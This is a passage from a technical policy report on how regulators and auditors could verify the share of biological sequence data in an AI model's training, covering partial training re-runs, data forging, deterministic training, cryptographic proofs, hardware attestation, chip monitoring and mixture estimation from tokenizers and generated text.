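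Whether it does depends on which segments the auditor re-runs. If the undisclosed DNA is in 5 of the 100 segments and the auditor re-runs 10 at random, the chance of missing all five is

(90/100) × (89/99) × (88/98) × (87/97) × (86/96) ≈ 0.58

so the auditor catches the developer only 42% of the time. To raise that to 95%, the auditor would have to re-run 45 segments, or nearly half the training. Berghoff gives a handy approximation for the chance of missing everything, e^(−av/m), where a is the number of altered segments, v the number re-run and m the total.

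The odds are much better if the developer spread the DNA more widely. In the table, the transcript lists 1.2 trillion tokens, half of them DNA, and omits another 300 billion.

| Segments containing undisclosed DNA | Undisclosed DNA in each, relative to the listed data | Chance that 10 re-runs include at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 times as much | 10% |
| 5 | 5 times as much | 42% |
| 20 | 1.25 times as much | 90% |
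| 50 | Half as much | 99.9% |
| 100 | A quarter as much | 100% |

If a developer spreads this much hidden DNA over the whole run, a single re-run should expose it. If it puts the DNA in a few segments, each contains several times more training than the transcript lists, and the weights will probably change much more there than elsewhere. An auditor who re-runs the segments with the largest changes, as well as some random ones, would therefore do better than 42%. Berghoff recommends favouring segments with large changes, but warns that a developer might be able to disguise them and that only a re-run can confirm how many training steps a segment contained.

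Frequent checkpoints also help, because the odds of catching the developer depend mainly on the number of segments re-run and hardly at all on their length. With 1,000 segments, 50 of them altered, 10 re-runs would still catch the developer 40% of the time while repeating only 1% of the training. A hundred re-runs would repeat 10% of the training and catch the developer more than 99% of the time. However, storing a thousand copies of the weights alone would take 30 terabytes.

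None of this helps much with a rule based on hazard. One measles genome is about a millionth of a 15-billion-token segment, so an auditor who re-ran the right segment would probably mistake the genome's effect for rounding error. Choi and colleagues say that their method does not detect small additions.

### Whether different data can produce the same weights

A successful re-run shows that the listed data could have produced the checkpoint, but it doesn't strictly rule out other data. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) raised this objection in a debate about deleting personal data from models. If the auditor accepts any result within some tolerance, several sets of records might qualify, and a developer could claim to have used whichever one suits it, which researchers call data forging.

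One reply is that the tolerance should be zero. According to *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024), Baluta and colleagues argued that a re-run with the original hardware, software and seeds should match exactly, and proved that existing forging methods can't produce an exact match. Suliman and colleagues thought zero tolerance too strict for auditors without the original hardware, so they measured how large the errors are in honest re-runs.

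Researchers repeated the training steps of four small models ten times each. The distance between the re-run weights and the originals was at most about 0.000001 in standard precision and about 0.0006 in bfloat16, a less precise number format common in large-scale training. When a forger had replaced every record in a batch, the distance was at least 10,000 times the largest distance for unaltered batches in standard precision, and about 100 times in bfloat16. But when the forger replaced only one record in a hundred and the model used bfloat16, the distance was sometimes no larger than for unaltered batches.

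Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) proved in *The Measure of Deception* that, under certain assumptions about the model, the set of records able to imitate a given update shrinks rapidly as the tolerance gets smaller. Someone drawing realistic data at random would almost never find such a record. The proof does not rule out forgery by someone who constructs records deliberately, but those records would have to be unnatural, and the auditor could look for them with statistical tests.

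The objection seems weaker for a composition share than for deleting personal data. The theoretical case for forging is strongest when the true and forged records come from the same source, since large batches from one source have similar average effects. But swapping DNA for similar DNA leaves the biological share unchanged. To lower the share, a developer would have to find English text that changes the weights in the same way as DNA, across billions of tokens and in an order dictated by the hash of the data, which is hard to imagine. Swapping a single virus genome for something harmless is a more realistic worry, and the bfloat16 results suggest that a loose tolerance might let it through.

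Proof-of-Learning raises concerns besides forging. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that researchers have reported systemic weaknesses in the method, and it treats robustness against dishonest developers as an unsolved problem.

### Removing the hardware noise

The tolerance causes much of this trouble and is also hard to set. Suliman and colleagues point out that if an auditor bases it on the rounding error measured on one type of graphics chip, an honest developer that trained on another type could exceed it by a factor of up to a hundred.

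The noise comes from rounding. A computer rounds after every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ in its last digits from a + (b + c). Chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary from run to run and between chip designs. *Hawkeye* (2026), a study of how to reproduce a graphics chip's rounding on an ordinary processor, includes a calculation that gives 0 on one Nvidia chip and 0.0020 on another.

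A developer can avoid the variation between runs by forcing its machines to do calculations in a fixed order. In the tests by Suliman and colleagues, this reduced the error to exactly zero when the same type of chip repeated the work. It slows training by as much as 37.9%, according to *DASH* (2026), which also describes a faster method for one of the slowest steps. *DASH* calls this approach, known as deterministic training, increasingly standard in industry. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, is deterministic from end to end. Developers train this way for their own reasons, such as tracking down bugs, but it also lets an auditor using the same equipment demand an exact match.

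Getting the same result on different chips is harder. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) achieved this on three types of Nvidia chip, for a full training run of an image model and for fine-tuning GPT-2. *Verde* (2025) introduced a library of operations that add numbers in the same order on all supported hardware. The library was part of a scheme in which at least two parties carry out the same training and a referee settles any disagreement. This at least doubles the computation, though the total overhead stays below tenfold.

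The largest demonstration so far comes from Gensyn, the company behind that library. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter language model on 400 billion tokens, using 48 Nvidia H100 chips for about four weeks. They released the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat any of the 80,957 steps on a consumer graphics card, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and should get exactly the same bits. Nobody could repeat the whole run on one such machine, so the researchers propose that many volunteers check different steps.

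A single seed determines the order of the data in OPEN-1B, so an auditor can reconstruct which tokens went into each step and count them by source. The published mix is 80% web pages, 12% code and 8% science and mathematics. Training used no document twice and sampled every source at the same rate, so each source's share of the files is also its share of the training data.

Exact matching would also make small additions detectable. One undisclosed virus genome would almost certainly change some bits of the weights, and an auditor who re-ran that step would notice. But checking 1% of the steps at random would find a single altered step only 1% of the time, so a regulator worried about one file would need someone to check nearly all of them.

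Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that this precision requires a fixed order, which is slower than the hardware's default order. Training OPEN-1B also used only about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 4% of the lower threshold in Executive Order 14110. Until someone demonstrates the method on a larger model, requiring determinism on one type of chip seems more reasonable.

### Cost, secrecy and reinforcement learning

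Re-running is fairly cheap for the models that a biological threshold is meant to cover. In the worked example, a tenth of the training is 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, re-running that tenth costs about $19,000. For a general model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the same fraction would cost about $14 million. A regulator could afford that occasionally, but not for every model and every update.

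Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because the auditor has to handle the developer's data, code and weights. Re-running only some segments limits what the developer must reveal. If the auditor picks a tenth of the segments in the worked example, it will see about a tenth of the text but about 27% of the DNA, because each stretch of DNA occurs three times in training and the chance of missing all three is 0.9³. The auditor also needs a small sample from every segment for the memorisation test. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the work on a computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer would give the auditor hashes in advance and bring the data and weights only to that cluster.

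Reinforcement learning does not fit the scheme as designed. The model produces answers, a program or a person scores them, and the model learns from the scores. A protein model, for example, might propose sequences and learn from the results of laboratory tests. The developer can't derive the seed from a hash of the training data, because the data doesn't exist yet when the hash is needed. Newer software may partly solve this. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) set out to make the programs that generate answers and those that learn from them agree bit for bit. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes another project that extended exact reproducibility to the whole process, and calls such reproducibility for large models a "tractable engineering problem". With tools like these, an auditor could load a checkpoint,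 regenerate the sequences and count them, as long as the developer had kept the scores.

A re-run also doesn't check models outside the transcript, so the developer could continue training the model after the audit and release the later version. Chan and colleagues propose that the auditor give a hash of the approved weights to the cloud company that will run the model, and that the company refuse to run any others. This doesn't work if the developer owns its machines. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a more ambitious remedy, in which the chips occasionally save a copy of the weights for inspectors to compare with the transcripts.

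Finally, the auditor needs suitable hardware. If the developer trained on thousands of linked chips of its own design, nobody else may be able to repeat even one segment. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer then repeat the segment on its own cluster and save checkpoints much more often. The auditor would pick one of the shorter stretches between checkpoints and ask the developer to repeat it in the same way, until a stretch is short enough to check on the auditor's machines.

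## Cryptographic proofs and hardware attestation

An auditor who re-runs part of the training sees the developer's secrets. But a regulator that only wants to know whether most of the data is biological just needs a yes or no that the developer can't fake. The two main ways to provide this without showing anyone the data are for the developer to supply a mathematical proof about it, or to count the data and train the model on chips that sign a report of what they computed.

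### Proving a count without showing the data

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The developer first commits to the data, for example by publishing the root of a hash tree, then runs an agreed calculation on the committed data and produces the proof. If the claim is false, the developer has a negligible chance of producing a proof that the auditor accepts.

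To make such a proof, the developer writes the calculation as a grid of numbers that must satisfy fixed equations. For a majority test on n tokens, row i could hold a label bᵢ, which is 1 for a biological token and 0 for any other, and a running total tᵢ that starts from zero. The equations would be

bᵢ × (bᵢ − 1) = 0

tᵢ = tᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ

2tₙ > n

The top line restricts each label to 0 or 1, the middle line adds up the labels, and the bottom line is the claim that more than half the tokens are biological. Further equations require each label to match the output of an agreed classifier for the committed token.

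The auditor can check a few random points instead of every row, because software encodes the columns of the grid as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. Proof systems typically use arithmetic with more than 10^70 possible values, so even at a degree of a trillion, a false polynomial has less than a 10^−58 chance of matching the correct one at a random point. The auditor learns that the claimed result is correct, but not whether the share is 51% or 99%.

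In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) present ZkAudit, a system that can prove statements of this kind. They put the cost of a demographic audit, which labels every training image and summarises the labels, at $108 for 1,020 images, or about ten cents each. At that price, labelling all 603 million records in the worked example (600 million web pages and 3 million stretches of DNA) would cost about $60 million. But the auditor could draw 2,400 random tokens after the developer has committed to the data, and request a proof about those alone. This would cost roughly $240, and probably less, since recognising DNA doesn't require a neural network.

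Secrecy is therefore not much of an obstacle to counting. It is much harder to prove that the counted data produced the model.

### Proving the training

In ZkAudit, the developer commits to its data, orders it using public random numbers, and trains from random starting weights or a public model. It publishes a proof for each training update and a commitment to the final weights. The auditor can then request any calculation on the data and weights, and the developer returns the result with another proof. The auditor learns the network's design but not its weights.

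Generating the proof takes a lot of computation because the grid has to represent all the arithmetic in every update. For MobileNet v2, a small image network, proving one update on a single image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. The proof was about 9 kilobytes in each case, and checking it took 10 milliseconds. The developer also has to train in the fixed-point arithmetic that the proof uses, so it can't add a proof to a model trained in the usual way. In tests on image datasets, training in fixed-point arithmetic reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

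Other proofs of training also cover only small models. A proof for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, took 72 seconds for one pass through 262,144 records (cited in *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024). Kaizen, a 2024 system, needs about 15 minutes for each update of VGG-11, an image network (reported in *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, cite a 2025 system that takes less than a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, but they still consider such methods too slow to be practical.

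This is still far from the scale of the model in the worked example, which is near the 10^23 threshold. If its developer used batches of 4 million tokens, training on 1.5 trillion tokens would take 375,000 updates. The model has 15 billion parameters, 1,500 times as many as the 10-million-parameter model. If proving time grew in proportion, each update would take up to 1,500 seconds to prove, and the whole proof would take up to about 18 years. Training the model itself would take about five days on 768 modern chips. The proof would probably take even longer than this estimate, because that test presumably used far smaller batches. The developer could split the work among many machines, but the total computation would stay the same.

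### Cheaper methods that prove less

zkLLMPoT works with much larger models because it leaves out the training. Despite its name, which is short for "zero-knowledge proof of training" for large language models, it proves what score a finished model gets on sequences that the auditor picks after the developer has committed to the weights. Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover the network's main operations, not a complete proof. The method can also compare two checkpoints, so an auditor could use it to run the memorisation test from the previous section without seeing the weights.

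Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, try to link a fine-tuned model to an approved dataset. An authority, such as a hospital, signs a description of the dataset. The developer fine-tunes a base model and calculates, for each layer,

B = Δw₁v₁ + Δw₂v₂ + …

where each Δw is the change in one weight and each v is a pseudorandom number that the developer can generate only with the signed description. The proof establishes that the signature is valid and that the developer calculated B correctly, and it takes less than a second to produce. But the formula works for any weight changes, whatever data caused them. Nothing in the published steps seems to stop a developer that holds the approved dataset from training on a different one. The method also takes the base model as given. As evidence of composition, it therefore seems little better than a signed statement.

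Another way to keep the data secret is to split it between two servers. In the scheme that Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, tested, the developer divides each number x into two random-looking parts, with

x = x₁ + x₂ (mod Q)

and sends one part to each server. Neither server can read the data alone, but together they can calculate the share and train the model. In the tests, calculating the share required about 0.01 gigabytes of communication. Training small classifiers took 18 to 35 minutes and between 229 and 1,438 gigabytes. The data also stays secret only if the servers' operators don't collude.

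To save money, the researchers also tried to infer the share from a finished model's weights. They trained 1,000 models on data with known shares, then trained a classifier to recognise the share from the first layer of weights. For the share of women in census data, the classifier made no errors at 0% or 100%. But its error rate for shares around 50% was 41%, little better than guessing, and a majority test needs the most accuracy near 50%. Training 1,000 copies of the model in the worked example would also cost about $190 million.

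Liu and Sharma replace the proof of each update with a signed record, which contains hashes of the data and a compressed fingerprint of the weights. Their software then repeats a random selection of updates to check the records. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, this slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%, which is low enough for routine use. But the program that signs the records runs on the developer's machines, and the practical version of the scheme assumes that the developer can't forge or alter it. Specialised chips can protect such a program better than software alone.

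### How a chip signs a report

Many modern processors can set aside an enclave, a protected area of memory that other programs on the machine, including the operating system, cannot read or change. When a program starts in the enclave, the chip calculates a hash of the program, called a measurement. The program hashes its input files as it reads them, processes them, and passes a short result to the chip. The chip signs the result and the measurement as one report, using a secret key that the manufacturer has certified. This signed report is a hardware attestation.

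The auditor checks the report's signature against the manufacturer's certificate, then compares the measurement with the hash of the program both sides agreed on. If the developer had changed one character of the program, the two would not match. The check takes very little work, and many auditors can use the same report.

Laminator applies hardware attestation to machine learning. One enclave reads the dataset and signs its hash together with a statistic, such as the share of records in a category. A second enclave trains the model and signs the hashes of the dataset, the network's design and the finished model. Because both signed reports contain the same dataset hash, an auditor can conclude that the model was trained on the dataset with the reported statistic.

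Hashing and signing took little extra time in the tests. They added 0.36% to the time needed to calculate the distribution of a 2-megabyte dataset, 2.05% for a 100-megabyte one, and at most 0.32% to training time. These percentages leave out the time added by using an enclave, because the comparison runs also took place inside one. The tests were small and ran on an ordinary processor. The largest model had 14.7 million parameters, and a text model with 2 million parameters took two and a half days to train.

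Large models need graphics chips. Nvidia's H100 can work together with a processor's enclave, and Laminator cites work in which larger models, including language models, ran this way with comparable performance. Laminator itself had not yet been extended to the H100, so its percentages don't show how much overhead attestation would add to a run on hundreds of chips.

Bloomfield and colleagues note that academic researchers don't generally have access to the hardware, which could also be a problem. For hazardous biological data, they favour trusted research environments, in which approved scientists bring their code to a secure facility and take away only checked results. The facility's operator could count the tokens itself, so the auditor would not have to rely on the developer's machines. Existing facilities have a track record in health research but not in large-scale AI training.

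### One attested count

A regulator could combine these parts into a single procedure. The table follows the worked example.

| Step | What the developer's machines do | What the auditor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Hash all the files and publish the root | That the files contain what they appear to contain |
| Start | Generate the starting weights in the enclave from a published seed | That the program has no hidden weights or data built in |
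| Loading | Check each file against the root while reading it | That the program can't take in data any other way |
| Counting | Label each token as it enters a batch and add it to a total | That the agreed classifier is accurate |
| Training | Update the weights with the same batch | That every counted token affects the update |
| Signing | Sign "more than half: yes" with the hashes of the program, the data and the finished model | The chip's defences and the manufacturer's key |
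| Release | Show the auditor the fingerprint of the model in use | That the developer uses no other model |

The counter counts tokens as they enter each batch, so it includes all three passes over the DNA and calculates a share of 60%. A counter that only read the files would calculate 33% and return "no".

At the speed of Laminator's 100-megabyte test, one processor would need about eight hours to hash the 2.7 terabytes of data once. Coordinating the machines would take more effort. Every machine that contributes to an update has to be part of the attested system, or the developer could feed in DNA data through one that isn't. If the run stops and restarts, the new report has to begin with the same hash of the weights that the old one ended with.

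Several of the trust points in the table concern the program, which the measurement identifies but doesn't show to work as intended. For example, a program could read a trillion tokens of text, count them, and multiply their effect on the weights by zero. The signed share would be well below one half even though the model had learned only from DNA. Someone who understands training software would therefore have to read the code before the regulator approved it. One review could cover many runs if developers used the same program.

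### False labels, inherited weights and the chip maker

A proof or attestation covers the committed data and the classifier's output, but it does not establish what the data really is. If a developer stored DNA in an unusual code that the classifier misclassified as text, the signed answer would be wrong even though every step had run correctly. An auditor who read the files might notice, but nobody reads them under this method. Showing an auditor a few hundred random passages in a secure room would be a sensible precaution. This would reveal almost nothing about the dataset as a whole and would very probably expose any miscoding large enough to change the result of a majority test.

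*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that trusted hardware can ensure that a program fetched its data from a particular website, but not that the website is correct. An enclave could download sequences directly from a public archive and sign a report of their origin, which would be good evidence that the sequences are biological. But for a rule based on hazard, the auditor would still depend on the archive's description of each virus and what it does.

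Inherited weights cause a more serious gap, as they do in logs. ZkAudit allows training to start from a public model, so a developer could fine-tune a biological model on text and still produce a valid proof showing a biological share of zero. The auditor should therefore accept starting weights only if they come from a published seed or from a model with its own attestation. Most existing models have no attestation, so for some years attestation would work mainly for models trained from scratch.

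Hardware attestation also depends on trusting the chip maker, because anyone who obtained the maker's signing keys could forge reports. This could matter for the Treasury's investment rules, since an American investor might accept a report signed by an American chip in a Chinese company's data centre but would have less reason to trust one signed by a chip from a Chinese manufacturer that the investor can't examine. Zero-knowledge proofs don't have this weakness, but they are currently far too slow. Researchers have also found ways to extract secrets from protected chips, and a developer with unlimited physical access to its own hardware may be able to defeat the protections.

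### Looking for unreported runs

Attestation shows what happened only on the machines that took part in a run, so the developer could still train another model, or continue training the attested one, on other machines. To find such runs, Shavit proposes monitoring the chips. At random moments, built-in software would copy the part of the model's weights in a chip's memory and save a hash of it. Inspectors would later visit a random selection of chips, read the hashes, and require a training transcript that accounts for each hash. A hash without a matching transcript would point to an unreported run.

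The random timing prevents a developer from swapping in harmless weights just before each copy. Inspectors would also look for physical damage, because most ways of tampering with a chip leave marks. Governments would keep a register of who owns each chip to stop developers from keeping secret stocks. Shavit thinks this is feasible because fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make suitable chips in 2023.

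A developer could also report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the previous one's final weights. If each run stayed under the computing threshold, none would count as regulated. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from weights that inspectors can regenerate from a short seed.

The number of inspections depends on the chance q that a randomly chosen chip holds a hash from the hidden run. For a monitoring period of T days,

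q = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−fT))

where H is the computing used by the hidden run, a the number of operations a chip performs in a day, C the number of chips the developer owns, and f the average number of copies a chip saves per day. To find at least one such chip with probability p, inspectors need to visit about

ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

chips in each period. Shavit uses a 90% chance of detection, 30-day periods and one copy every ten days. If a developer owns 100,000 chips, catching a run of about 10^26 operations takes only 60 inspections a year, but catching one the size of GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23, takes 24,300. By the same formula, a run of 10^23 operations, the lower threshold in the 2023 order, would take about 76,000. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so this developer alone could need up to 76 inspectors. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy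 Agency had about 280 for the whole world in 2021.

Shorter stages are even harder to find. In the earlier example of a text model fine-tuned on DNA, the biological stage took 9 × 10^21 operations. To find a stage of that size at a developer with only 1,000 chips, inspectors would need to make about 700 visits a month. Monitoring is therefore much better at catching a hidden chatbot than a hidden biological model.

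A developer could also use chips outside the system. By 2023, manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Shavit would exempt some chips at first, because there is no simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. He acknowledges that unmonitored chips set a minimum size for the training runs that inspectors can reliably detect. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, the eight chips in a single server could complete a run of 10^23 operations in about a year.

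## Estimating the data mixture from tokenizers and generated text

All the methods so far need something from the developer, such as its files, logs, checkpoints or chips. An American investor looking at a Chinese AI company may get none of these, and a regulator may want a rough figure before deciding whether to demand them. Mixture estimation infers what share of the training data came from each of several categories, using evidence available without the developer's help. Many developers publish their tokenizers, anyone with access to a model can collect its output, and the weights of open models are free to download.

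### What the order of merges reveals

Most language models split text into tokens using byte-pair encoding. Before training the model, the developer runs a program on a large sample of data. The program starts with single characters, counts every pair of neighbours, and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. In English, t and h might become "th", and later "th" and e might become "the". The program repeats the count and merge on the updated text tens of thousands of times and saves the merges in order.

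Each merge shows which pair was the most common at that point, which depends on the mix of data. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for estimating the mix from these merges. Suppose a developer trained a tokenizer on English and computer code, and an auditor counts pairs in samples of each. The counts per million characters below are invented.

| Pair | English | Code |
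|---|---|---|
| Two spaces | 1,000 | 60,000 |
| t and h | 25,000 | 8,000 |
| Semicolon and new line | 0 | 30,000 |

If the two spaces are the first merge, they must have been at least as common as "th" in the developer's data. With c as the share of code,

60,000c + 1,000(1 − c) ≥ 8,000c + 25,000(1 − c)

so c is at least 32%. If "th" comes next, ahead of the semicolon and new line, then

8,000c + 25,000(1 − c) ≥ 30,000c

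so c is at most 53%. Two merges have already narrowed the share of code to between 32% and 53%.

A real tokenizer provides thousands of merges, and each merged pair had to be more frequent than every other pair at that step. Some of the resulting inequalities will contradict each other because the auditor's samples are not the developer's exact data. Hayase and colleagues therefore allow violations and find the shares that minimise the total violation. This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, and the hardest cases took up to a day to solve.

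The researchers tested the method on tokenizers they had trained themselves. For mixtures of five human languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points, compared with 20 for random guessing. The error rose to about 1.3 points for five sources of mostly English data, such as books, web pages and Wikipedia, because these sources share most of their vocabulary. The auditor's samples also have to resemble the developer's data. When the researchers trained tokenizers on web pages in ten languages but counted pairs in Wikipedia articles, the typical error rose from under 0.02 points to about 1.7.

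### Why a tokenizer may show no DNA

DNA should be easy to find this way if the developer included it in the tokenizer's data. DNA has only 16 possible letter pairs, so each accounts for about 6% of the pairs in a genome on average, roughly twice the share of "th" in English. Merges such as AA or TG would appear near the top of the list.

But the result would be a share of the characters in the tokenizer's data, which doesn't measure how often the model was later trained on each file. If the tokenizer in the worked example had been trained on a representative sample of the developer's files, the estimated DNA share would be about 11%, even though DNA made up 60% of the tokens processed in training.

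The estimate for that model would be zero, because its developer used one token for each DNA letter. This requires no merges, so the merge list would reflect only the English. Tokenizers that cut DNA into fixed groups of six letters have the same problem, because their vocabulary is all 4,096 possible groups, whatever genomes the developer used. Some DNA models use byte-pair encoding, and the method might work for them, but Hayase and colleagues tested it only on languages, code and ordinary documents.

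A tokenizer's training data can also differ from the model's. Hayase and colleagues estimated that the tokenizer of Meta's first LLaMA model was trained on 23.1% books and 11.3% web pages, while Meta reported 4.5% books and 82% web pages for the model. The researchers suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mix, with more books because their vocabulary is more standard. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) lists LLaMA's pretraining data as the source of its tokenizer's training data. Both could be right if Meta drew on the same sources in different proportions. An auditor who relied on the tokenizer would still have overestimated the share of books in the model's data about fivefold.

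Many developers don't train a tokenizer from scratch. OLMo and Pythia use one that EleutherAI trained on the Pile for an earlier model, GPT-NeoX, although OLMo's training data is different. For Llama 3, Meta copied 100,000 merges from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokenizer and added 27,744 of its own. If a developer reuses a text tokenizer and then trains a model on DNA, the merges contain no information about the DNA.

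A developer who wants to hide the mix can try withholding the tokenizer's ordered list of merges. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that a tokenizer can work without this list and that the vocabulary alone is harder to exploit. The developer would also have to shuffle the vocabulary, because Hayase and colleagues can reconstruct the merges from a vocabulary listed in the order it was created. Shuffling may not hide everything. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) studies the related question of whether a tokenizer's developer used a particular dataset, and finds the best evidence in the rare tokens, not in the merge order.

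### Sampling what the model writes

Generated text is more direct evidence of the data mixture than the tokenizer is, because it comes from the model itself. A model trained to predict the next token should, when it generates text without a prompt, produce each kind of text about as often as that kind appeared in its training data. *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models* (2024) framed the problem this way and made preliminary estimates from generated text.

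Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, showed that a model's output can reveal subtle features of its training data. They began with public datasets that different teams had filtered from the same web crawls. Two machine learning researchers who tried to tell passages from two of these datasets apart were right 63% of the time, while a small language model trained for the task was right about 87% of the time. The model relied on slight differences in formatting, vocabulary and subject matter.

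These differences, which Mansour and Heckel call fingerprints, survive training. The researchers had three language models, each trained on a different dataset, generate thousands of passages, each starting from a single token. A classifier trained only on the original datasets identified the right dataset for 89.2% of the generated passages, almost the same as its 89.8% accuracy on original text.

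The researchers then tried to estimate the training mixtures of two models with 1.3 billion parameters, one trained on four sources and the other on seven, in known proportions. They gave each model 2,048 random one-token prompts and counted how many of the resulting passages the classifier assigned to each source. The counts were close to the true proportions for most sources. The main error was that the classifier partly confused Common Crawl with C4, a dataset filtered from Common Crawl. It assigned almost no passages from the four-source model to arXiv or Stack Exchange, which that model had not been trained on.

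### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

*LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction for such mix-ups. The method needs only the model's output and reference documents whose categories are known.

The auditor trains a classifier on the reference documents, 5,000 for each category in the main experiments. The auditor runs it on other documents with known categories and records how often it confuses each category with each of the others. The auditor then has the target model write many passages in response to neutral prompts, which don't ask for any particular kind of text, runs the classifier on these passages, and averages its outputs. A program searches for the mixture that would produce this average, given the recorded confusion rates.

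With two categories, the last step takes one line of algebra. Suppose the classifier recognises 95% of DNA passages and mistakes 1% of text passages for DNA, and that it labels 40% of the model's output as DNA. If the true share in the output is s, then

0.95s + 0.01(1 − s) = 0.40

s = 0.39 / 0.94 ≈ 41.5%

so the correction adds 1.5 points. This could decide a majority test, because an observed 48% would correspond to exactly one half.

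For a rare category, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the classifier's false-positive rate. If the classifier labels 1.2% of the output as DNA and its false-positive rate is assumed to be 1%, the formula gives a true share of 0.2%. But if the false-positive rate on this model's output is actually 1.2%, the true share is zero. An auditor would need to know that rate to within a small fraction of a percentage point to find a small amount of hazardous data.

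With more categories, the auditor arranges the confusion rates in a table and solves for all the shares at once:

observed share of category j = Σᵢ (true share of i) × (rate at which the classifier labels i as j)

The program requires the shares to be nonnegative and add up to 100%. If two categories look almost the same, their equations are nearly identical, so small errors in the observations cause large errors in the estimated shares. Treating C4 and Common Crawl as separate categories reduced the method's score on the smaller LLaMA model from 95% to 42%.

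In practice, the correction matters less than the classifier. Luo and colleagues compare results with and without the correction for five models, and the correction improved the scores by about one to four percentage points. Replacing their classifier with a simple one based on word counts lowered the score on OLMo-1B by more than nine points.

### Results on models with known recipes

Luo and colleagues tested the method on LLMScan, a benchmark they built from eight open models whose developers had documented the training mixture. They scored each estimate by its overlap with the documented mixture:

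overlap = 1 − ½ × (sum of the absolute errors in all categories)

This is the fraction of the estimated mixture assigned to the correct categories. The factor of one half is needed because each misassigned percentage point produces two errors, one in the category it belongs to and one in the category it was assigned to.

| Models | Categories | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 (7 and 65 billion parameters) and OLMo-1B | 6 broad sources | 94–95% |
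| Amber-13B | 6 broad sources | 79% |
| GPT-Neo and two Pythia models | 17 parts of the Pile | 62–66% |
| StarCoder | 87 programming languages | 30% |

Summing membership scores, which estimate whether individual records were in the training data, did worse on all eight models. On LLaMA-1, most versions scored around 35%, which is also the score for guessing that all six categories have equal shares.

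The scores fall as the categories become more alike. For StarCoder, the method estimated Java's share of the data at zero when it was 13%, and Python's at 27% when it was 9%.

Luo and colleagues also tested the method on OLMo-3, which they had left out while settling the details. The overlap was 86%. The table shows the result, with LLaMA-1's recipe for comparison.

| Category | True share of OLMo-3's data | Estimate | LLaMA-1's recipe |
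|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 76.9% | 75.4% | 81.6% |
| Code | 7.1% | 12.4% | 4.5% |
| Wikipedia | 0.04% | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| Books | 12.6% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| arXiv | 0.8% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Stack Exchange | 2.6% | 0.4% | 2.5% |

The web estimate is good, but the books estimate is less than a third of the true share, and the Wikipedia estimate is about 200 times too high. The overlap is still 86% because the web dominates the data. An auditor who guessed, without examining OLMo-3, that it had the same recipe as LLaMA-1 would have scored 89%. The same guess would also have beaten the method on Amber, 81% to 79%, but not on OLMo-1B. A high overlap on models with similar recipes is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on a model with an unusual recipe.

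Overlap is even less informative about a rare category. If 1% of a model's data were virus sequences and the estimate put them at zero, the overlap could still be 99%. The method estimated small categories poorly in these tests. For OLMo-1B, it put arXiv at 0.09% of the data when the true figure was 2.3%, and Stack Exchange at 0.08% when the true figure was 2.9%.

The Pile includes three collections of biomedical text, which are the closest the benchmark comes to biological data. The largest, an archive of research papers called PubMed Central, makes up 16.7% of the data, but the estimates ranged from 3.4% to 7.4%. The method attributed some of the missing share to a small collection of grant abstracts, but its estimates for the three collections combined were still too low, at 10% to 15% against a true 20.6%. All of this is text about biology, so we can't tell from these results how well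 the method would work on biological sequences.

### A planted category

Luo and colleagues also tested the method on data they controlled. They trained copies of GPT-2 on about 12 billion tokens from seven sources, with 5%, 10% or 20% of the tokens replaced by toxic text. The method estimated the toxic share at 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%.

An error of two or three points would seldom change the outcome of a majority test, but it would be a bigger problem for a rule based on hazard. All three estimates were too high by a similar amount, so the method might also give 2% or 3% for a model trained on no toxic text. The evaluation did not include such a model. If the method does give 2% or 3% in that case, an auditor could not use it to distinguish a small amount of the category from none.

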